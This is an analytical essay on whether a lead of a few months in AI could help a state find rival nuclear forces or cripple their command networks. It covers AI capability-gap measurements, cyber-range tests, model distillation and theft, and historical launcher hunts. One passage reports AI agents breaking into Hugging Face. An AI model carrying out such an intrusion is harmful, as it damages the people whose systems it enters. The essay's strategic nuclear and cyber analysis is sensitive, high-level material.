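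A seeker with many kinds of sensor needs only one of them to expose a disguise. A camera could see the metal reflectors that confused a radar program in the experiments, and a printed decal would probably make little difference to radar. If a disguise has a 70% chance of fooling each of five independent sensors, it has only about a 17% chance of fooling all five. Winter-Levy, presenting the argument that AI could find submarines, told 80,000 Hours that it could combine sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar with intercepted signals and human intelligence.

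The false evidence also has to be consistent. The seeker may recognize a dummy launcher as fake if it appears on radar but never refuels, sends a message or receives a visit from its crew. The hider has to coordinate these signs of activity for months, and near-frontier AI could be very useful for planning them. But testing the deception on its own cameras and radars won't protect the hider from a type of sensor it doesn't know the seeker has.

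A seeker that combines sensors must decide whether to attack when they disagree. Suppose each of three independent sensors misses 2% of launchers and mistakes 1% of ordinary trucks for launchers. If the seeker attacks only when all three detect a launcher, it will miss about 6% of launchers. If it attacks when any one of them detects a launcher, it will miss almost none, but it will also attack about 30 out of every 1,000 ordinary trucks. That may be manageable in a small area with few vehicles, but across a road network with 300,000 trucks, it would mean almost 9,000 false targets.

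These figures also assume that the sensors fail independently, but the hider will try to make them fail together. A tunnel blocks cameras, radar and heat sensors at once. A decoy built on a real launcher's chassis, with a working engine and a crew, could fool most sensors because it would produce many of the same signals as a real launcher. Underwater, where searchers rely mainly on sonar, a good recording of a submarine might be enough. If one AI combines the data from all the sensors, a deception that exploits a flaw in that AI could defeat them all.

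More sensors therefore help the leader most against careless deception, and a lead of several months also seems most valuable there. A newer AI might detect flaws that the laggard's own AI missed when checking the deception, such as a decoy's heat fading too evenly or false radio messages following a pattern. If a decoy matches a launcher on every sensor, a longer lead wouldn't help until the leader had built a new kind of sensor.

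## Measured gaps between AI systems, and cyber attack on nuclear command

Several organisations now measure how far the best American AI models lead their rivals. Most of their 2026 figures fall between four and nine months, close to the seven months that Pimpale uses for China. A gap of that size could matter most in a cyber attack, which can be fielded sooner than any other route to a disarming strike because it needs no new satellites or submarines.

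### How many months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. From January to late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed model. Epoch AI calculated this gap for each day by finding the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The gap grows to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher than the older closed model's.

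The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

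CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the two countries' models directly and estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied a gap of about two months. Much of the difference comes from which tests each side used. DeepSeek's model was within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, but on a programming test that CAISI had never published, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

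Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows the same pattern. In Z.ai's own tests, it beat the leading American models at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks.

Some reports give the gap in test scores instead of months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who found the best Chinese model only 3% behind on LiveBench, a general test, with 81.1 against 83.4. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on the test are rising. If the test is easy for both models, their scores will be close even if their abilities differ greatly.

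The newest figure is the least certain. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, says the gap could grow to nine months because American companies are making their models harder to copy and Chinese companies are finding it harder to rent advanced chips. It gives no method for the estimate.

| | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
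| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models, many subjects | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro and American models, five subjects | about 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and American models | perhaps up to 9 |

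The eight-month gap corresponded to a big difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task were more than 12 times DeepSeek V4-Pro's. If DeepSeek V4-Pro completed a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would complete it about 93% of the time.

The gap also changes from week to week. It is smallest when the laggard releases a model and then grows until its next release. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. An attacker could wait until the gap was wide, so the average gap understates the lead the laggard has to worry about.

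### From models to countries

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States. The two were similar in the spring of 2026 because the best Chinese models were open. In Epoch AI's May data, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, while the best American model scored 159.4. If Chinese companies start keeping their best models closed, as Alibaba has with Qwen 4, the gap between open and closed models will make China look further behind than it is. A strong open model from an American company would make China look closer than it is, although China could download that model too.

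Pimpale expects Russia to depend on free models that are several years behind the leading models, but the best free models of 2026 were only months behind. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing them, a lack of chips and trained people may hold Russia back more than the quality of the models it can get.

Public tests also don't cover the models that either side keeps private. Epoch AI warns that leading closed companies don't always release their most capable models, which would make the true gap larger than four months. A Chinese military laboratory could also have a better model than DeepSeek's public ones, but it would need many advanced chips, which Chinese companies are already short of.

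Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that chips are China's main constraint. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but she says cheap power can't replace the advanced chips and memory China lacks. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next AI chip will do about a twenty-fifth as many low-precision calculations per second as Nvidia's newest. The chip shortage matters much more for training the next model than for using an existing one to check a limited set of military systems. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 10,000 runs of that length would cost under half a million dollars.

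Differences in how quickly each military adopts new models could widen the gap or close it, and none of these tests measure adoption speed. Suppose the laggard's companies are seven months behind. If the leader's cyber forces start using a model nine months after its release and the laggard's forces take only three months, the leader's military is one month ahead. If those delays are reversed, it is 13 months ahead.

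Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to feel safe slowing down. Nobody gave her a clear answer, and the policies she looked at seemed to assume that a larger lead was always better.

### Tests on simulated networks

The best public evidence on how well AI can carry out a whole attack comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

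In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave these results.

| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and seven successes with anything from 35% to 93%. The average step reached is better evidence that the American models were well ahead. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stops partway lacks the cyber skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going.

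Progress was still quick. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.5, from April 2026, as only the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. By July, four closed models and Kimi K3 had completed this one. Other models could finish within a few months of the leader, but the leader still finished much more reliably.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

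A nuclear command network is a much harder target than the systems in either test. On the range, the attacker starts with access to the network, the designers have made sure there is a way through, nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. ExploitBench also gives the model a copy of the faulty software along with the repair. An attacker trying to silence a nuclear force would often have neither, and the most important networks have no connection to the internet. Parts of them may be so old that they contain very little software. An attacker can jam or bomb a voice radio, but it has no software flaws for a model to find.

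These results show that AI can attack small, badly defended company networks by itself. They don't show how much a seven-month lead would help against an isolated military network, because the lead wouldn't help until the attacker had a way in. That might come from a spy, a careless contractor or tampered equipment, and arranging it could take years. Access already gained through ordinary espionage would therefore be valuable, because better AI could exploit it within weeks.

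### Copying and stealing models

On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation on a large scale to copy abilities from American models, according to the Korea Times. Several Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Because distillation requires access to the leader's model, it lets a laggard follow the leader but not overtake it, and the laggard can't use it to copy a model that the leader keeps for its own military.

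Distillation may also pass on some skills better than others, and The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is so weak at developing cyber attacks. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against cyber misuse, so a copier would collect few good examples of that skill. If so, a laggard four months behind in general could be considerably further behind in cyber attack, the skill that threatens its command network. American companies are also hiding more of their models' reasoning, which makes copying harder.

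If the laggard stole the leader's model weights, it would close the gap at once. It would have the same model the leader was using to look for flaws, could remove the safeguards, and could run the same search on its own systems. It would have to search quickly, because the leader would go on to train something better. A theft every six months would help the laggard far more than a single one, but each would risk discovery, and the leader would presumably guard a secret military model more closely than a commercial one.

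### Finding flaws and repairing them

The laggard's main defence is to find flaws in its own software before the leader uses them, and there was good evidence in 2026 that AI helps with this. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.6 model found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as serious, equal to almost a fifth of the serious flaws it repaired in 2025. Anthropic also says its Claude models found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software.

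Then Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders, who could previously only make attacks expensive, can now win decisively.

The same numbers are less comforting for a laggard. Opus 4.6 searched Firefox in February, but hundreds of flaws remained to be found in April. GLM-5.2 reached roughly the level of Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks in June. A laggard that searched its command software with GLM-5.2 and repaired every flaw it found might still have left many for an attacker using Mythos Preview. The comparison is imperfect because the April total includes bugs from every source, and *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with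 Claude Mythos Preview* credits better methods of directing the models as well as the models themselves. Still, it suggests that complex software is in the middle range of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where being ahead gives the attacker many usable flaws.

Nuclear command software ought to be easier to clear of security flaws than a browser, because it can be much smaller and doesn't have to open files from untrusted sources. The laggard also has the source code, which the leader may not have. The laggard could run an open-weight model inside an isolated network to look for flaws without sending secrets to a foreign company.

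Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a flaw private for months after fixing it, because some users are slow to update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using repairs that were public but hadn't yet reached users. A model six or seven months behind the best was good enough, because the repair showed where the flaw was.

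Armed forces can keep repairs to their own software secret, but many also use commercial software, and an attacker can study its public repairs while officers are still testing them. On an isolated network, somebody has to carry in each update by hand and make sure that it doesn't block a valid launch order or let a false one through. If the leader finds a flaw six months before the laggard does, and the laggard needs another six months to test and install the repair, the flaw is usable for a year. Cutting the AI gap to three months or repairing twice as fast would each reduce that to nine months. As in the software-only case of the timing model, a laggard may gain as much from better maintenance as from better AI.

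Defenders can also use an older model during an attack. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, answers that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Nuclear forces have far more money than hospitals, but their procedures may be even slower to change. Hugging Face also didn't keep the agents out, and responding after a break-in might be too late for a nuclear command network.

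### What happens if command fails

If the leader disables the laggard's command network, the laggard's weapons still work, so the attack only delays retaliation. How long the delay must last depends on the weapon. Thirty minutes could be enough for the leader's land-based missiles to hit missiles in silos and mobile launchers still in garrison. Against submarines already at sea, a 30-minute delay is almost useless unless the leader knows where they are. In Stefanick's model, finding them in protected waters took months, and no government would take that long to get a message through to its submarines.

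Nuclear-armed states also have several ways to send a launch order, such as buried cables, satellites and long-wave radio. The United States has aircraft that can transmit orders to submarines and silos if its command centres on the ground are destroyed. If five channels fail independently, an attack needs about a 98% chance of disabling each one to have a 90% chance of disabling them all. If channels share software, one flaw could expose several of them at once. Keeping one channel technically different from the rest may protect the state with weaker AI better than an AI model that is three months newer.

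Some arrangements let forces retaliate after every communication channel has failed. Britain's letters of last resort, for example, are backed by submarine crews who can launch without a code from London. The letter may tell the commander not to retaliate, but the attacker doesn't know what it says. Cutting the submarine's communications would remove one of the signs that Britain still exists, so it could bring the commander closer to opening the letter.

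Russia's Perimeter system has a similar purpose for a much larger force. By most accounts, the Soviet Union brought it into service in the mid-1980s, and leaders switch it on in a crisis. If it then detects nuclear explosions on Russian soil and loses contact with the high command, a small crew in a protected bunker can launch rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The current version of those rockets is apparently the Sirena-M. An attacker that silenced the high command and then struck the silos would create both conditions for using Perimeter. It would therefore have to disable Perimeter too, and little reliable information about the system's present state is public.

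China may be more exposed because it stores its warheads separately in peacetime, and its forces need orders to bring them to the launchers before anyone can fire. An outage that began before those orders went out could prevent most of the land-based force from retaliating if the leading state used the time to strike the storage sites. China could reduce the danger by keeping some launchers armed, or by giving launcher crews standing instructions for what to do if communications stay silent for a long time. Neither precaution requires advanced AI, but both would make it easier for a crew to launch by mistake, for example after an ordinary communications failure.

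## What past contests between hiding and finding show

No country is known to have used advanced AI to hunt for a rival's nuclear weapons. But several countries have used a large lead in sonar, satellites, codebreaking or air power to look for an opponent's submarines, launchers or bombers. Most of these leads amounted to years or decades, whereas the best American AI models are only months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

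### Soviet submarines

The most successful known search for a nuclear rival's hidden weapons was the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. The US Navy's hydrophone network, SOSUS, used a layer of deep water that carries sound long distances with little loss. It could detect a submarine from hundreds of miles away but locate it only roughly (Long and Green 2015, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*).

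Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. American attack submarines used SOSUS detections to meet them on the way, then followed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. If an attack submarine lost its target, aircraft and SOSUS could often find it again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet submarines they were following.

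The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s with the Delta class of submarines, whose missiles had a much longer range. A Delta could threaten the United States from waters near home, where the Soviet navy could protect it and the sea was too shallow for SOSUS to listen over long distances. Although the Deltas were still fairly loud and the Soviet Union had not caught up in sonar, it escaped much of the American advantage because its submarines no longer had to sail past the hydrophones. The period of greatest American advantage, from the late 1960s to the early 1970s, had lasted well under a decade.

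Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the Americans had succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines partly because of geography and partly because the submarines were noisy. Later Soviet submarines were quieter, and by the end of the Cold War the Americans had lost much of both advantages.

The US Navy kept trying to track Soviet submarines. It built ships that towed long lines of hydrophones close to Soviet waters, developed temporary networks that it could lay at short notice, and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said the navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and had attack submarines following those at sea. He was confident that it could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice, which is a weaker claim than saying it could sink them all.

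Ford and Rosenberg (2005) explain in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* that American strategy in the 1980s openly included threatening these submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war. This strategy also required a very large fleet. Stefanick counts 96 American attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, almost twice as many as in 2022. A navy with better AI would still need enough submarines to follow every target.

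### Soviet bases and mobile missiles

Outside experts have sometimes badly underestimated the searching side. In the 1950s, the U.S. Air Force was already finding Soviet bomber bases that most analysts at the RAND Corporation thought could not be found in such a large and secretive country. American interrogators had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including German scientists and prisoners of war, and spy planes and satellites later supplied information the interviews had missed. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew the bases were being found, noted in 1960 that the Soviets kept no bombers on ground alert and needed six to eight hours just to load them.

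The Soviet Union solved this problem in the 1960s by building many more missiles, putting them in hardened silos, and cutting the time it needed to launch them from hours to minutes, rather than by hiding its bases better. A laggard that can't stop the leader from finding its weapons can still make them harder to destroy before it launches them.

In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile carried on a truck. That July, Ronald Reagan signed a directive calling for an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to an official history by the National Security Agency, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50% to 75% of the Soviet force. Out of 100 launchers, that would leave 25 to 50, so the government was plainly aiming to limit the damage from a Soviet attack.

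The United States was far ahead in electronics and satellites, but much of the equipment came too late. The Air Force wanted a stealthy drone that would circle over the launchers and watch them continuously, but the Cold War ended before it was ready. A 1988 study found that the Air Force could develop the ability to retarget ten land-based missiles in just under 12 minutes, but the upgrade didn't enter service until the 1990s.

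Intercepted radio messages may have worked better. Long and Green cite a Russian officer who, relying on Western press reports, wrote that intercepts had revealed the positions of the SS-24, a missile carried by train. But the NSA removed the two pages on mobile missiles from its history before releasing it. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, expects critics to object to how often Long and Green rely on words such as "likely" and "could have". That objection is much stronger for mobile missiles than for submarines, because naval officers have described what they did.

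### Hunting launchers in conventional wars

In the best-known launcher hunt, in Iraq in 1991, the American-led coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against mobile Scud missiles. According to the American government's Gulf War Air Power Survey, aircrews reported destroying around 80 launchers, but investigators could not confirm any of them. Aschenbrenner uses this war as his model of a decisive technological lead, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. With that lead, the coalition won the war easily but failed at hunting mobile launchers, the part of the war that most resembles a disarming strike.

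Long and Green think the Scud hunt is a poor guide to a hunt for nuclear missiles. The Americans had not identified Iraq's launch sites and hiding places before the war. Iraqi crews communicated by courier and land line, which gave the Americans little to intercept but tied the launchers to main roads. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to hide. Scuds were also inaccurate and carried conventional warheads, so pilots had less reason to take risks to destroy them. And the United States was not going to bombard the desert with nuclear weapons to make up for not knowing exactly where the launchers were.

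These are good reasons to expect a prepared nuclear attacker to do better than the coalition did, but not all of them favour the attacker. A laggard today could also use couriers and land lines if it accepted slower orders, and its AI could help it plan around the delay.

NATO had a similar experience in Kosovo in 1999. Serbian forces kept moving their air defences and used decoys to protect their armour. During the war, NATO claimed to have destroyed about 120 tanks. NATO later reduced its count to 93, and Newsweek reported in 2000 that an American team searching the ground could verify only 14.

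In Ukraine, Russia has had its own satellites and a large supply of long-range missiles for hunting HIMARS, the truck-mounted rocket launchers that the United States began sending in June 2022. Russia's defence ministry soon claimed to have destroyed some, but the first loss that outside observers could confirm came in March 2024. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden decoys had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Ukraine also had help from American intelligence, so it was not simply the weaker side.

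Israel did considerably better against Iran in June 2025. Its aircraft could fly over much of the country within days, and it said it had destroyed or disabled about half of Iran's missile launchers in the 12-day war. Iran still fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and was firing on the last morning. Destroying half the launchers, if the count is accurate, greatly reduced the damage from conventional warheads, but the missiles Iran did fire would have been a disaster if they had carried nuclear warheads.

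Ukraine has also attacked part of a nuclear force. Its drones hit Engels, one of Russia's main bomber bases, in December 2022, and other bomber bases later. Its much larger strike in June 2025 succeeded mostly through surprise. Ukraine spent about a year and a half preparing it and launched the drones from trucks parked near the bases. It said it had hit 41 aircraft, many more than satellite images showed destroyed. The bombers stood on known airfields, so Ukraine didn't need to search for them, and it had no general lead in technology over Russia. Russia then scattered its other bombers. It did not answer with nuclear weapons, although its silos and submarines were untouched.

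| | Leader's advantage | Hider's response | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet submarines, 1960s to 1980s | Years ahead in sonar and quiet submarines | Longer-range missiles, protected waters, quieter submarines | About a decade | Tracking became harder but continued |
| Soviet mobile missiles, from 1985 | Better satellites and electronics | Launchers that could leave their bases | In place before the new American equipment | Unknown, since records are secret |
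| Iraq, 1991 | 20 to 30 years, by Aschenbrenner's estimate | Hiding places, couriers, decoys | Ready before the war | No confirmed launcher kills |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Control of the air, precise bombs | Movement and decoys | Weeks at most | 14 to 93 tanks, against 120 claimed |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Russian satellites and long-range missiles | Quick moves and wooden decoys | Weeks | No confirmed loss until March 2024 |
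| Iran, June 2025 | Control of the air, good intelligence | Continued firing from surviving launchers | 12 days | About half the launchers, by Israel's count |
| Russian bombers, June 2025 | Surprise | Dispersal after the attack | Too late for the aircraft hit | At least seven bombers destroyed |

Seven cases are too few to calculate how much each year of lead improves a seeker's chances. Only the Soviet Union and Russia were hiding nuclear weapons, and no hider had AI comparable to what China has now. The wartime claims exaggerate the seekers' success, but secrecy leads outsiders to underestimate it, because a government that can find a rival's launchers has strong reason to hide that ability. The seekers in Ukraine and Iran could also try again the next day, but a country making a disarming strike could not.

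These cases suggest that a general lead in technology does not directly give a country the ability to find everything. Simple countermeasures worked against seekers whose technology was decades ahead, and the Soviet Union regained much of its safety at sea while still behind in sonar. But seekers did best where they had studied their targets for years or caught them at known bases. A leader that had already done this work could need a much smaller lead in AI.

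### The first-strike study of 1961

Even after finding a rival's weapons, leaders must still decide to attack. In the summer of 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened to end Western rights in West Berlin by December. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, with over 3,400 bombs it could deliver. An intelligence estimate later that year found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, all at one test site and on low alert, according to The American Prospect (1994).

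Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, disliked the existing war plan. It would have sent up to 2,300 aircraft and missiles against a single list of bases and cities, and its size alone would have warned the Soviets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected it to kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

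Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, proposed planning a much smaller surprise attack in case a war over Berlin went badly. He counted 88 targets: 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases on the way to America, and 16 missile sites. The staging bases could wait for a second wave. Some of the other 62 targets were close enough together for one bomber to hit two, so 41 bombers would be enough. He assumed that a quarter would fail to arrive, so he planned to send 55. They would fly in low, from many directions, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. The first wave would kill perhaps 500,000 to a million people.

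Kaysen thought his raid had "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success". He admitted that there might be more missile sites than he knew of, that bombers might have moved to other airfields, and that missile submarines might be at sea. Planners gave the existing war plan an 87% chance of exploding at least one weapon on an average target. At that rate, an attack on 62 points would miss about eight. Kaysen's raid would have had more surprise but fewer bombs per target, so its rate could have been higher or lower.

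He also estimated that if a strike partly failed and only a few megatons hit American cities, 5 million to 13 million Americans would die, or 3% to 7% of the population. In his tables, one Soviet intercontinental missile carried seven megatons and one heavy bomber carried four, so a single surviving missile or bomber could have killed that many.

*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) reports that on 20 September General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers, told President Kennedy that he doubted the latest estimate of about 20 Soviet launch pads. Other generals at the meeting disagreed with him. When Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviets could fire, he was told it would take up to three hours if the crews were on routine standby and the missiles had no fuel, but only five to ten minutes if everything was ready. Kaysen's 15 minutes would have been too long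 against crews on full alert.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing plan and never took up the smaller one. At a White House meeting on 10 October, the Pentagon official Paul Nitze urged Kennedy to consider striking first if nuclear war seemed close. He argued that the United States could "in some real sense be victorious", but might lose if it let the Soviets strike first. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, records that he was disagreeing with his boss, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. A week later Khrushchev dropped his deadline.

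Kennedy therefore never had to choose, so the case is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. He had reasons to hold back that had nothing to do with the odds. In July he had already heard a briefing on the likely death tolls, and National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014) gives his comment: "And we call ourselves the human race." But he was interested enough in the proposal to ask detailed questions, and on 23 October he approved a set of responses for Berlin, the last of which was general nuclear war.

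The opportunity, if there was one, soon passed. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* describes an official 1962 study that still projected the United States would come out of a nuclear war in a superior position. The next year's study found no advantage for either country, even if the United States struck first. According to these studies, a huge lead in weapons stopped giving the United States an advantage within about two years of Kaysen's memorandum. Historians still disagree about whether the United States could ever have limited Soviet retaliation in these years.

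### How much damage is acceptable

Kaysen and Nitze thought the number of surviving Soviet weapons mattered a great deal. By contrast, Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that military superiority means little once each side can destroy the other's society after absorbing an attack, a condition known as assured destruction. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter applied similar reasoning to China. They argued that the United States could not reduce Chinese retaliation enough to justify the danger of trying, since a frightened China would be more likely to use its weapons early.

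Brendan Green replies in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that Cold War leaders kept spending on ways to find and destroy each other's weapons because they thought the balance could change, rather than treating it as a safe stalemate. Matthew Kroenig argues in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) that a country expecting to suffer less in a nuclear war can run greater risks in a crisis. Both arguments support damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do.

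Part of this dispute is about how damage grows with the number of warheads. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen recalled Pentagon calculations of how much destruction was enough to deter an attack. Because people and industry are concentrated in big cities, each additional 5% of casualties takes more weapons than the last. So the first few warheads to get through do the most harm. Cutting the number that arrive from 200 to 100 might save fairly few people, while cutting it from ten to two could save many millions.

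Damage limitation is therefore useful mainly when the strike is already close to perfect. This supports Glaser and Fetter when the rival's arsenal is large and strengthens Green and Kroenig's case when it is small. Long and Green similarly argue that improvements in finding weapons might work against smaller forces, even though they would have done little against the late Soviet one.

The lead in AI that an attacker needs depends heavily on how much damage it will tolerate. As an invented example, suppose that an attacker with no lead would miss 10% of a rival's 100 mobile launchers, and that each year of lead halves the share it misses. In each row, the attacker wants a 90% chance of success.

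| Launchers it will allow to survive | Largest share it can expect to miss | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 6.6 years |
| Up to 3 | 1.8% | 2.5 years |
| Up to 10 | 7.1% | 6 months |

If four months of lead halved the misses, the three leads would be about two years, ten months and two months. Two people could therefore agree about the technology but disagree about whether a six-month lead was dangerous, if only one of them thought a government might accept ten surviving launchers.

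Missing one submarine is worse than missing a few mobile launchers, because a single Russian submarine carries about seven times as many warheads as three launchers. Chinese submarines carry far fewer, so being willing to lose a few cities lowers the necessary lead more against China than against Russia. Few governments would say in advance how many cities they would accept losing, and the laggard can't safely assume that the number is zero.

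### A strike that nobody can rehearse

A government can test a missile, a sensor or a computer program, but it can't test a disarming strike as a whole. The Cuban missile crisis suggests how this can affect a decision. On 21 October 1962 General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the Air Force's tactical aircraft, briefed Kennedy on an air strike against the Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to McNamara's notes of the meeting (National Security Archive, 2024), Sweeney planned hundreds of sorties on the first day against an island close to Florida, yet said he could not guarantee destroying every missile. Many of Kennedy's advisers had recommended the strike, but he announced a naval quarantine instead.

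A government paper from the year before, *Consequences TN War 1961* (1961), lists ways a first strike on the Soviet Union could go wrong. The Soviets might have missiles that American intelligence had missed. They might be warned, perhaps because somebody broke radio silence, and scatter their forces. American weapons might work less well than they had in trials. The paper also says the attacker would have advantages, since warning signals are usually ambiguous and the first explosions would probably cause great confusion.

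Some parts of a strike are easier to practise than others. The US Navy followed real Soviet submarines for years, which is a much better test than any simulation, but it never had to sink them all within minutes while the Soviet navy tried to stop it. There was less evidence about how an attack on silos would go. Pimpale mentions a secret American study in 1983 which found that the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. No test flight could have shown that hundreds of missiles would work together in a real attack.

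In the invented example, a cautious president might demand a strike that would succeed even if the true share of missed launchers were four times what the analysts expected. That takes two more halvings, or two more years of lead. An attacker willing to accept ten surviving launchers would then need a lead of two and a half years instead of six months, and one willing to accept three would need four and a half years.

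Better AI could shrink this margin by running more realistic simulations and finding mistakes in the plan, but it would help much less with the rival's unknown behaviour. Iraq's hiding places surprised the coalition in 1991 even though Iraq had far less advanced technology.
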